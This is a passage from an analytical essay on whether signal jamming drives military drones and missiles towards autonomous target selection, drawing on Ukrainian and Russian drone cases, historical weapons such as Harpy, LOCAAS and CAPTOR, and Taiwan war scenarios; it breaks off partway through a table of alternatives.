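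Armies adopted new links on a large scale first, but they were trying out autonomy while they were still searching for links. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Gerans that Russia began to modify in mid-2025 received AI components as well as cameras and modems. Molniyas got target-finding equipment along with their cables. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could use AI to search for and select targets. In September OBOZ.UA credited Ukraine with the first combat use of drone swarms that could choose and destroy targets on their own.

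The V2U drone is evidence for both sides of the dispute. Russia apparently built it to work without an operator, as one would expect if jamming pushes weapons towards autonomy. Then in early 2026 Beskrestnov reported that the Russians had fitted it with a mesh modem, so they evidently still thought a connection worth adding (Militarnyi, *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*).

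Armies may have bought links first because glass fibre and Chinese modems were on sale and reliable target search was not, so the order doesn't show that commanders preferred a human decision for its own sake. Links are also easier for outsiders to notice. A modem in a wreck has a maker's name on it and live video ends up on Telegram, but software on a burnt chip may leave no trace. Target lock makes the order harder still to interpret, because it is an alternative to a better link for dealing with video loss in the last seconds, but still leaves the choice of target with a person.

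Defenders of the argument can reply that all these substitutes are local, costly or temporary, and much of the evidence supports this reply. A fibre-optic cable typically reaches 20 km, and perhaps 50 km at most. The Russian mesh reaches 150 to 175 km, but only with relays in the air and ground stations near the border. Neither would help an aircraft over an enemy's sea, 1,000 km from its base. Ukraine has no cheap long-range mesh and has been more exposed to losing its connections. *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) reports that in mid-October the speed at which Ukraine's terminals lost their connection fell within a day from 160 km/h to between 60 and 80 km/h, which is too slow for all but a few fixed-wing attack drones to stay in the air. The limit later rose again.

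The reply is weaker on cost. A $5,740 modem or a $1,000 reel costs more than a $500 FPV drone, but much less than the lorries, locomotives and air defence systems that the drones destroy. Target search would need its own processor and better sensors on every weapon, as well as testing, for which no army has published a cost. A relay that survives can also serve several attacks, which spreads its extra cost across them.

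Some of these links are more temporary than others. Russia lost Starlink overnight, and Beijing could in theory stop the flow of modems and fibre to either side. But fibre-optic drones have been in regular use since 2024, and troops still counter them with nets, shotguns and scissors. Even a temporary link lets people go on choosing the targets, as long as a new one is available by the time it fails. Russia's experience suggests that the gap between links can last for months, and an army that expects to fight a short war may not have that long.

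## What a weapon does for itself when the link is lost

Even good links fail on some flights. A fibre-optic cable can snap, and a drone that dives steeply can point its Starlink antenna away from the satellite. The weapon's remaining tasks depend on how much a person decided before the link failed.

### Finding the way

When a person has chosen a fixed target such as a fuel depot, the weapon only has to reach it. If the enemy is also jamming GPS, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but the errors add up. A drone that misjudges the wind by 5 metres per second drifts 300 metres off course in a minute, which is about how long it takes to fly from the edge of a Garant jammer's zone to the centre.

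A camera can correct the drift. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks system in which a neural network compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. Matching a landmark such as a crossroads in both images gives the drone's position and removes the accumulated error. The drone can then return home or fly on until it picks up satellite navigation again.

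An older method uses the shape of the ground. The drone measures its height above the ground with a laser or radar and subtracts this from its altitude above sea level to get the elevation of the land below. After a few kilometres it has a profile of hills and valleys to compare with a stored map. Russia's V2U attack drone carries a downward-facing laser sensor that may serve this purpose, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

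The best medium-range strike drones of Ukraine's special operations forces have terrain matching as a backup for when weather, hills or jamming cuts them off from their distant operators, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026).

Both methods can fail. Snow or cloud can hide the landmarks, and height profiles look much alike over flat steppe. A wrong match is more dangerous than no match because it sends the drone off course. One expert says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone sent 200 km by itself could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

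Navigation software doesn't select targets. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares the camera's view with a map for the final correction, and that a person should still make the final decision. Once the link is lost, a commander can no longer call off the attack if, say, a bus stops beside the target.

### Holding a target that a person has marked

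A weapon needs more than navigation to hit a vehicle that may drive away. With target lock, the pilot marks the vehicle in the camera picture while the link still works. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds the closest match in each new picture and steers to keep the vehicle in the centre.

Simple trackers don't identify what they follow. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the tracker on Russia's cheap Molniya drone. After the operator has locked on, it follows an object that moves and stands out from its background, without classifying it as an armoured vehicle or anything else. According to UNIAN's account of a Business Insider article, Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, calls this kind of automation relatively easy. Developers can start from OpenCV, a free image-processing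 library.

Such software is also easy to confuse. If a lorry passes behind trees or close to a similar lorry, the drone may follow the wrong one, and with the link gone no pilot can correct it.

The pilot also has to mark the target before the link fails, which limits the range at which target lock can help. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, a lorry 6 metres long covers about 11 pixels at 300 metres, which may be enough to follow, but only two at 1.6 km. In the earlier example of a jammer at the target, the 2 kbit/s command link failed at 300 metres and the 50 kbit/s link at 1.6 km, so target lock could finish the attack with the slower link but not with the faster one. A lens with a 10-degree view would put about 14 pixels on the lorry at 1.6 km, but the pilot would then see a strip only 280 metres wide.

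Target lock therefore works well against a small jammer on a vehicle but poorly against a Garant, which cuts a drone's Starlink connection about 2.5 km out.

### Target lock in the field

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that target lock was very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. He blamed both Russian jamming and the design of many drones. On the Hornet, a steep dive or hard turn can break the Starlink connection even without jamming, and target lock then completes the attack.

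The Hornet's software helps select targets as well as hold them. UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that it highlights, classifies and ranks objects in the picture, and that an operator then approves the ones to strike. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that the AI's precise role is very difficult to establish. Trench Art presents the drone as an answer to Russian jamming along Russian supply roads. According to the fuller accounts, the drone still needs a link so that the operator can approve targets.

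The TFL-1, a separate Ukrainian module, can turn several types of drone into target-lock weapons. On the LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone, the operator controls only the speed in the last phase, according to the defence ministry. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit of the Khartiia brigade, showed CEPA an attack on a vehicle about 20 km from the launch point. The connection was poor, but the lock held and the drone dived on the vehicle.

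Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that the Russians intercepted, in which a Ukrainian drone continues towards its locked target after losing its signal. The drone was still sending pictures that the Russians could receive, so it had presumably lost only the command link.

Target lock is common on both sides. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has rolled out dozens of such systems and installed some in thousands of drones. Bondar found that basic AI functions are standard on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a Russian drone that at first cost about $300. The Russians reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with 400 of the more sophisticated Lancets. Target lock also avoids the weight of a cable, so the Molniya keeps its range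 and full warhead.

Individual claims need more caution, because a video of a hit rarely shows whether a person or software was steering. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on an AI feature that takes over the final approach. But when the manufacturer publicised a Lancet hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists told Bondar's researchers that the flight path looked human-piloted.

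### How many more drones hit

In July 2024 a Ukrainian claim put the hit rate at 30 to 50 per cent under manual control and about 80 per cent with AI. The manual figure is plausible, since Jajcay's team succeeded in 43 per cent of its sorties. The AI figure is now mainly of historical interest because the software and radios have changed. Public counts to test it against are also hard to find.

By Jajcay's count, his team lost about 37 per cent of its drones to jamming from both sides and interference from other drones. To raise the hit rate from 43 per cent to 80, target lock would have had to turn every one of those losses into a hit, unless it also prevented some of the team's other failures. Many of the drones probably lost contact before the pilot could see the target. If half of the 31 per cent lost to enemy jamming were jammed late enough for the pilot to have marked the target, and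 target lock turned four in five of those into hits, the hit rate would have been about 55 per cent.

The more recent data are limited. Euromaidan Press reports a trial in Donetsk of the Bulava, a Ukrainian strike drone, in which all five launches hit despite camouflage and intense electronic warfare. A drone that hits 55 per cent of the time would hit with all five launches in about one in 20 such trials, and a developer is more likely to publicise a perfect trial than a poor one. A convincing test would fly the same drones against the same jammers with the software on and off, and count every launch.

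Still, target lock can be worth buying even if its hit rate is below 80 per cent. The table shows the cost per hit, calculated by dividing an illustrative drone price by the drone's hit rate.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control only | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| Target lock, break-even | $600 | 48% | $1,250 |
| Target lock, cautious estimate | $600 | 55% | $1,091 |
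| Target lock, 2024 claim | $600 | 80% | $750 |

An extra $100 pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 40 to 48 per cent. A more expensive drone needs a smaller improvement. Euromaidan Press puts the Hornet at $5,000 to $12,000, and at the lower price a rise of less than one percentage point would cover the $100.

On cost per hit, an army has little reason to pay for target search where target lock works. The cheapest version of the Nvidia Jetson Orin, the small computer that investigators have found in several Russian weapons, sells for $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Adding one to a $500 drone brings the price to about $750, not counting a better camera. To match target lock's cost per hit, that drone would have to hit every time if target lock hits 80 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of the time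 if target lock hits 55 per cent.

### Searching for a type of target

In target search, a person sets the type of target and the area to search but does not mark a particular object, so the software has to recognise one itself.

The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and gives each a label and a score. The developer sets the score above which the drone attacks. Lowering this threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more of the wrong things.

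How often the weapon attacks the wrong thing also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of military lorries and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for them. In a district with two military lorries and 200 other vehicles, it would flag 1.8 lorries and 4 other vehicles on average, so more than two-thirds of the vehicles it flagged would be wrong. On a closed military road with the same two lorries and five other vehicles, about 95 per cent would be right. Preset limits on area and time can therefore improve accuracy as much as better software, if the planners know who else will be there.

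In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and said that it hit 41 aircraft. According to the headline of the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, a summary of a Business Insider story, the AI found and struck targets when drones lost their signal. In UNIAN's more modest version of Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. Conditions were unusually good, since the drones started close to the bases, people had chosen the bases and routes, and parked military aircraft are hard to mistake for anything else. If people had also chosen each aircraft, the software was doing something close to target lock. Neither version says how many of the 41 aircraft were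 hit by drones relying on the software.

### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia's V2U is a better candidate for a weapon that really searches for targets. Bondar accepts the Ukrainian claim that it picks its own targets, and judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The hardware supports her judgment. V2Us that the Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch.

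Recognition software and a computer to run it are stronger evidence that a drone searches for targets than a missing modem is, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need a modem either. Bondar writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is odd, because YOLOv5 assigns objects to classes.

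Accounts of the V2U's behaviour in combat are less certain. Bondar cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. But V2Us from the following weeks still had modems, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes the connection as two-way, so an operator might have redirected the seven. In September, news reports collected in the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) said that V2Us without communication links had injured people at a market. The OECD's monitor classifies such reports but doesn't examine wreckage.

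The best-documented case is a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a filling station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that about six Molniya drones flew together without transmitting. They had cameras and Jetson computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The data was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the objects the drone would attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the filling station and that the software was meant to select a target there, such as a propane tank.

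Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in showing that Russian weapons are indiscriminate. But the reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

A person selected the filling station, and the software chose the tank as the part to hit. Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on which of the two counts as the target.

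Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths resulted from this flying error, not from a wrong choice of target, and a pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall. Most debate about target search concerns mistaken identity, but a weapon that nobody can steer can also kill people by crashing.

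Jamming can't stop such drones by cutting a link, so the defenders of Zaporizhzhia have tried to confuse the software instead. They have propped up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks and hung roughly 240 miles of netting. A weapon that finds its own target can keep working without a link, but it relies on images that the enemy can alter cheaply.

### Ukraine's own experiments

Ukraine has also tried target search. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that drones with full authority to select targets killed people in a 2024 test. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this, and that officially Ukraine doesn't field weapons that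 select and engage targets without a person.

Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that all systems then on the battlefield kept a human substantially involved. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* adds that he mainly meant the choice of target. His statement fits the Ukrainian experiments if he was talking about weapons in regular use. It also agrees with CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which found that AI typically takes over single functions rather than the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets. But his statement doesn't describe both armies if Bondar and the investigators in Zaporizhzhia are right that Russia was already flying weapons that made the final decision without a person.

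### Choosing among targets

When a drone finds several possible targets, it needs a rule for picking one. The Hornet's software can rank them, but an operator approves the choice. Without a link, the ranking alone would determine the target, with no operator to approve it.

A person choosing which lorry to attack may know things the camera doesn't show, such as that it carries fuel or that another drone has just disabled it. An expert told UNN that AI can't yet make this kind of choice and can only head for the object that best matches its stored images. If drones that can't communicate all use the same rule for picking the most valuable target, they may all attack the same lorry. If six drones each pick at random among six lorries, they will hit only four different lorries on average, even if none misses. Losing the links between drones therefore wastes weapons even when each drone recognises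 its targets perfectly.

Russia's V2U drones may be able to coordinate without radio. They fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and Bondar suggests, as an inference from images, that they may use their cameras to tell one another apart by these markings. A group that coordinates by sight would be very hard to jam, but it would have to stay close together in clear air.

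### Is jamming the reason?

Jamming convincingly explains why drones have target lock. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Ukraine sought drones with machine vision because jamming was cutting drones' signal before impact. At that time, drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart on their own. Molloy says FPV drones gained terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable in response to the same problem. Bondar calls the Molniya's target lock "a pragmatic response to EW [electronic warfare] rather than an ambition for full autonomy".

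For target search, the V2U is the best evidence that jamming drives the change. Bondar says that the Russians developed such weapons under pressure from electronic warfare, loss of GPS and heavy attrition. Removing the modem left the Ukrainians no link to jam. The Molniya's history is also consistent with a lost connection driving the change, because test flights with AI guidance began in May 2026, three months after SpaceX cut off Russia's Starlink terminals. But SpaceX's decision was not jamming, and the V2U was in combat a year before that decision. The Russians also hadn't given up on links, since they later put a mesh modem on the V2U. All this is inference from wreckage and dates, since the designers haven't explained their choices.

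Ukrainian officials and companies often give reasons other than a lost link for taking autonomy beyond target lock. Brave1, the government's defence technology platform, said in 2025 that autonomous detection and destruction of targets was critical for saving resources, and that the time between detection and destruction was key. Fedorov said in March 2026 that more autonomy would help drones detect targets faster and support decisions. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics acknowledged that autonomy is valuable when a signal disappears, but added that Ukraine needs it to manage a fast-growing fleet. These people have weapons or policies to promote, but a company could sell autonomy just as well by talking about jamming.

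The Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, destroys itself if its link fails, even though it can lock on to a target and intercept it autonomously once a person has confirmed the attack. Its makers therefore can't have added autonomy to cope with jamming. Agris Ķipurs, the company's chief executive, says autonomy lets small armies do more with fewer people.

Saving crew time can also justify target search, even when it raises the cost per hit. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes each, so a crew flying four an hour without a break would score 1.7 hits at his success rate. Suppose the same crew could launch ten searching drones an hour at $750 each, and only 30 per cent hit. The crew would then score three hits an hour, at $2,500 a hit instead of about $1,160. An army with plenty of drones and too few crews might accept the higher cost even if nobody were jamming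 it.

Jamming accounts for most of the move to target lock and part of the Russian move to target search. In Ukraine, speed and the shortage of operators are at least as important as jamming in the case for more autonomy. Better radio links would not remove those reasons, so a country that wanted people to keep choosing targets could not rely on better links alone.

### Does target lock lead to target search?

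Target lock can look like a step towards full autonomy, because both need a camera, a processor and software that steers towards an object in the picture. The Hornet's software already proposes targets, so removing the operator's approval might be a small change to the program. The strongest example is the Molniya, which began with a simple lock on anything that stood out. Two years after its first reported use, the Russians were testing it with software that picks its own aim point.

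The opposing view is that target lock makes full autonomy unnecessary. For perhaps $100, it deals with the most common problem, a link that fails shortly before impact, and a person still chooses the target. Once an army has target lock, target search helps only when the link fails before anyone has marked a target. Some of those attacks need only navigation, and a better link may save others. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a member of Ukraine's Azov Corps said that his unit had put Starlink on its strike drones and could hit much deeper with basically the same drones, at no greater cost.

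The first view is partly right about the engineering. Following a marked lorry is a different problem from recognising an unmarked one, because only recognition requires software that can distinguish the lorry from everything else on the road. Sas was speaking of following a marked target when he called the work relatively easy. The second view is right about demand, and the numbers in use support it. According to Meduza, until the summer of 2026 armies had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of attacks on targets that a person had chosen.

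The Molniya had target lock as standard, but the Russians still went on to test target selection. Target lock reduces the military need for target search but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't ease the shortage of crews. It also can't help a weapon that has to be launched before anyone has seen its target and then fly beyond the reach of every link.

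## Missions in which no link can be relied on

The argument from jamming is most likely to hold for missions in which no link is dependable. Armed forces built weapons for several such missions decades ago, so there are real designs to examine.

### Radars that switch on and off

The crew of a mobile air-defence battery can protect itself by switching on its radar briefly, firing and moving. An attacker may know that the battery is somewhere in a valley, but not exactly where. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy drone for this problem. It circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives at their source. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the drone "fully autonomous" and claims "unmatched mission success in combat" without giving a figure.

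A working link would add little to a Harpy attack on a radar, so the weapon would probably exist even if nobody could jam the link. The radar may transmit for less than a minute, and a seeker that detects only radar signals can't show an operator what is around the antenna.

Harpy's choice of targets is also limited, because it attacks only radars. A radar's frequency and pulse pattern reveal a good deal about its type, but not who is standing beside it, and not always which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, so a drone hunting S-300 radars would need tight limits on its search area to spare friendly ones.

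The newer Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar seeker, so it can attack targets that transmit nothing. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* described the camera guidance as "man-in-the-loop". IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". If that means attacking without an operator's approval, it goes far beyond hunting radars, and the case for the older Harpy doesn't apply.

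Most comparable weapons keep an operator. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 drones that circle before attacking. Makers advertise most drones of this kind with a two-way link through which a person approves the strike and can abort it. Bode and Watts say it's unclear whether any army has ever used Harpy in its autonomous mode.

### A ship that has moved

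Long-range anti-ship missiles are a harder case, because the target can travel a long way before the missile arrives. If nobody is watching the ship and it may have turned in any direction, it can be anywhere within a circle of

area = π × (speed × time)²

The table applies this to a ship at 30 knots, about 56 km/h. The last column assumes one other vessel for every 500 km² of sea.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the ship can be | Area | Other ships in the area |
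| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 2.7 km² | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 9.3 km | 270 km² | 0.5 |
| 30 minutes | 28 km | 2,400 km² | 5 |
| 1 hour | 56 km | 9,700 km² | 19 |

An hour is a realistic delay between locating a ship and a missile reaching it. The US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in the early 1980s, and *Tomahawk Part 2*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, says that its targeting reports were usually less than an hour old. At 900 km/h, the missile took another half an hour to fly its effective range of about 250 nautical miles (460 km).

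If the missile's seeker scans a strip 30 km wide, covering 9,700 km² takes about 22 minutes and 320 km of flying. The ship keeps moving during that time, and the circle grows to nearly 18,000 km². According to Naval Gazing, the need to fly a search pattern cut the real missile's range by a similar distance, 370 km, from 450 nautical miles to 250.

One position report, arriving when the missile is ten minutes from the target, cuts the search area to 270 km², a circle less than 19 km across that the seeker can cover in one straight pass. Fewer than 50 bits can give a position anywhere on earth to within about 10 metres. Course, speed, time and a security code bring the message to perhaps 200 bits, which even a very slow link can carry in a second. The missile only has to receive the message, so it does not reveal itself by transmitting.

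The target ship can't easily jam that message. Ten minutes before impact, the missile is 150 km away. If it flies 30 metres above the sea and the ship's jammer is on a 30-metre mast, the curve of the earth blocks the jamming until they are about 45 km apart. A friendly aircraft at 15,000 metres has a radio horizon of around 500 km, so it can transmit to the missile from far behind it. The enemy would need to put jammers in the air along the missile's route or drive off whatever is watching the ship. Shooting down the observer may well be the better plan, because without one there is no updated position to send.

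If no report arrives, the missile can search, fly to a fixed alternative target, or crash into the sea. The first anti-ship Tomahawk searched by flying a winding path, listening for enemy radars and using its own radar to lock on, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. In one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships and 61 hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended ship. About one hit in ten was on a neutral ship, which an admiral might tolerate in a world war but which would be a disaster in a crisis.

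The Navy never fired the missile in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval weapon choice* attributes the missile's short life to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away.

Its modern successor, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), tries to recognise the particular ship. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, says in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the missile depends less on network links and GPS, and that its "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" can work from less precise information about the target's location. Defense Media Network describes a test in which the missile detected three target vessels by their radio emissions, identified the right one, attacked it autonomously and hit within several feet of the aim point.

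That result is good, but it came from one missile and three vessels that were all transmitting. In combat, a captain may switch off his ship's radars or sail beside a sister ship with identical ones. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in fiscal 2024 that it did not have enough data to assess the operational effectiveness of LRASM 1.1.

Under US policy, such a missile can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew can expect the selected ship to be the only one in the seeker's view. That is plausible if the search area contains an average of half a ship besides the target, but implausible if it contains 19, unless the software can tell the ships apart. A one-second message can therefore determine whether the missile attacks a ship that a person chose or searches for anything that resembles it. Even then, it searches only for a narrow type of target, within an area and time that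 people can set beforehand.

### Missile launchers deep inside a country

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small weapon called LOCAAS to hunt ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and drove off. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that it could fly up to 70 miles (113 km), search 62 square miles (160 km²) and destroy anything there that matched its library of approved targets.

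A launcher at the centre of the area LOCAAS can search, driving at 60 km/h, can leave it in about seven minutes. A weapon flying at 400 km/h takes 17 minutes to cover 113 km. By then the launcher could be anywhere in roughly 900 km², of which LOCAAS could search less than a fifth. Roads narrow the possibilities, and some crews hide nearby instead of driving off. In other cases, the weapon has to be close when the launcher fires, or somebody has to tell it where the launcher went.

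LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer search. Work says a datalink could have solved the problem but would have added cost and "new operational vulnerabilities". This is the clearest case of a military accepting most of the argument from jamming but rejecting its conclusion, since the Pentagon judged that a link would make the weapon expensive and vulnerable and still chose not to field one that could do the job without a link.

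Better recognition software might change that judgement, although a missile launcher is a large lorry and its owner can build cheap decoys. Some mistakes would also be worse than a wasted weapon. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an aerial camera can't show which one is loaded. Weapons sent to search for DF-26 launchers could therefore destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone having decided to do so.

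A controller closer to the launcher could avoid some of these errors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, controllers in the air or on the ground send position updates that help the American StormBreaker glide bomb hit moving targets from a distance. But somebody still has to see the launcher, and hundreds of kilometres inside a well-defended country that requires a stealthy aircraft, a satellite that happens to be overhead, or soldiers on the ground who may not escape.

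### Under water

Seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. The power of a signal falls to about a seventh every

250 ÷ √f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 10 kHz that distance is 2.5 metres, so ten metres of water weaken the signal by about 35 dB. At 1 MHz it is 25 centimetres, and ten metres of water cost nearly 350 dB, which no transmitter can make up. Navies do reach submarines near the surface at the lower frequencies, but the transmitting antennas are enormous and the messages are slow and go only one way. Such a signal could in principle carry an order to call off an attack. It could never carry a picture back.

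Sound travels well in water, but at only 1.5 km per second. A message sent to a drone 50 km away takes 33 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 33. If the sound link carries 1 kbit/s, which is optimistic over that distance, a coarse 12-kilobyte image takes 96 seconds to send. Anyone listening may also detect the signal.

A torpedo can trail a guidance wire, much as a fibre-optic drone trails its cable, if the submarine that fired it stays within reach of the wire. An underwater drone can also surface and raise an antenna, but it risks being seen. Neither method suits a weapon that has to wait unnoticed for weeks.

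The US Navy fielded a weapon for that job in 1979, long before modern AI. The CAPTOR mine was anchored to the deep ocean floor and held a torpedo. Its sonar screened out surface ships and detected submarines, and the mine released the torpedo when it identified a hostile one. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects that deep and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. People had decided nearly everything in advance except which submarine the mine would attack and when.

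The claim that a weapon without a link must find its own target is about as strong under water as it is anywhere, and it holds there even without enemy jamming. But the CAPTOR mine, which attacked submarines, was safe for civilians largely because only military vessels travel submerged in the deep ocean. A mine or drone that attacks surface ships has to distinguish warships from civilian ships such as ferries.

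### A war over Taiwan

In a war over Taiwan, enemy attack would be the main cause of lost links. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect an invasion to open with simultaneous attacks on Taiwan's satellites, digital networks and navigation signals, followed by thousands of air and missile strikes on targets such as headquarters and radars. The Chinese simulation indicated that jamming Starlink over the whole island would be a huge task, but China wouldn't have to rely on jamming, because the strikes could also destroy ground stations, relay drones and the crews who fly them.

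The study proposes that Taiwan meet the invasion fleet with large numbers of drones that "remain effective despite extensive communications and GPS jamming". It divides the sea into layers by distance from the shore. Long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water attack between 80 and 40 km out. From 40 to 5 km, sea mines slow the landing craft and channel them towards one-way attack drones. Over the last 5 km and on the beaches, crews fly short-range drones at ships they can see.

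A fibre-optic cable can easily cover the last 5 km, and the longest reels could cover most of the middle layer, though nobody has shown that they work reliably over waves and among dozens of ships. An antenna on a 1,000-metre ridge has a radio horizon of 130 km, so even from 50 km inland it could reach a drone at the outer edge of the area. China would try to destroy such antennas, and an aircraft jamming from above the fleet would be closer to the drones than their operators would be. Still, most of this battle would take place at ranges where people in Ukraine fly drones by hand every day.

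The United States would be much worse off than Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, coined the word "hellscape" in 2024 for his plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that unless US troops are on the island, those drones need a longer range and will cost more. The drones would also need longer links, so the case for weapons that search for targets on their own is stronger for the United States than for Taiwan.

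Commanders could limit the search for an invasion fleet to a strip of water off the landing beaches. A preset limit on the type of target would be less reliable, because China plans to carry supplies on requisitioned civilian ships, which may be hard to tell apart from ships carrying civilians. Software that attacks only warships would let the supply ships through, but if it could also attack ferries, it might sink one full of people trying to leave.

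In a two-day wargame in November 2025, former officials and outside experts played the American and Chinese sides to test submarine drones with a range of over 1,000 km. Garlauskas (2026) describes the game in *Aquatic Tiger*, a report for the Atlantic Council, another Washington research group. The organisers assumed the drones would stay submerged and silent, and would act mainly on instructions programmed before departure.

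The drones did best in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, where they swarmed and sank Chinese ships trying to pass. At the northern end of the Taiwan Strait they were the main American force, because the US team wouldn't risk its few attack submarines there. Inside the strait, which is shallow and narrow, the Chinese destroyed them faster than replacements could get in. Garlauskas concludes that large numbers of the drones would be useful but not decisive.

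The game gives some evidence about where silent underwater drones would be useful. It can't show that they would find the right targets, because the organisers assumed what the drones could do and a control team decided the results. It also shows how quickly a conflict can escalate. During the Chinese quarantine, an apparent torpedo or underwater drone sank a Chinese frigate. The Chinese team assumed the Americans were involved and moved to a full blockade and missile strikes. A government trying to stop such an escalation would want to recall its weapons, but a silent drone 30 metres down might not receive the message for hours.

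Taiwan's armed forces slowed the mobile internet for the first time during live-fire exercises in August 2026 to simulate attacks on the network, according to *Han Kuang Tests U.S.-Style Command Practices & Taiwan’s Defense Mobilization* (2026) by FAPA, a pro-Taiwan advocacy group. A slow network is a milder test than the opening blow that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe, and it would still carry a 200-bit approval.

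American purchases suggest that the Navy expects links to work some of the time, since planners would have little reason to buy weapons and drones with datalinks if they were sure that no link would survive. The Navy has authorised the purchase of 837 seekers for a new anti-ship Tomahawk, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*. The missile also has a two-way datalink, and Sauer and Fabey (2026) judge in *Iran conflict 2026* that US forces probably used it in combat for the first time against Iran, though that is little evidence of how the link would fare against China. The next LRASM, the C-3, combines software that helps to identify targets with links to satellites, drones and strike aircraft, according to Keller's *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*. A joint statement to the Senate Armed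 Services Committee (2024) said that the Navy's Triton surveillance drone would gain a Link 16 connection for LRASM targeting that year.

### What the alternatives cost

Commanders who don't want a weapon to search for its own target have four main alternatives.

| Alternative | What it keeps | Military price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only fixed targets | A person picks every target before launch | Ships at sea and mobile launchers escape |
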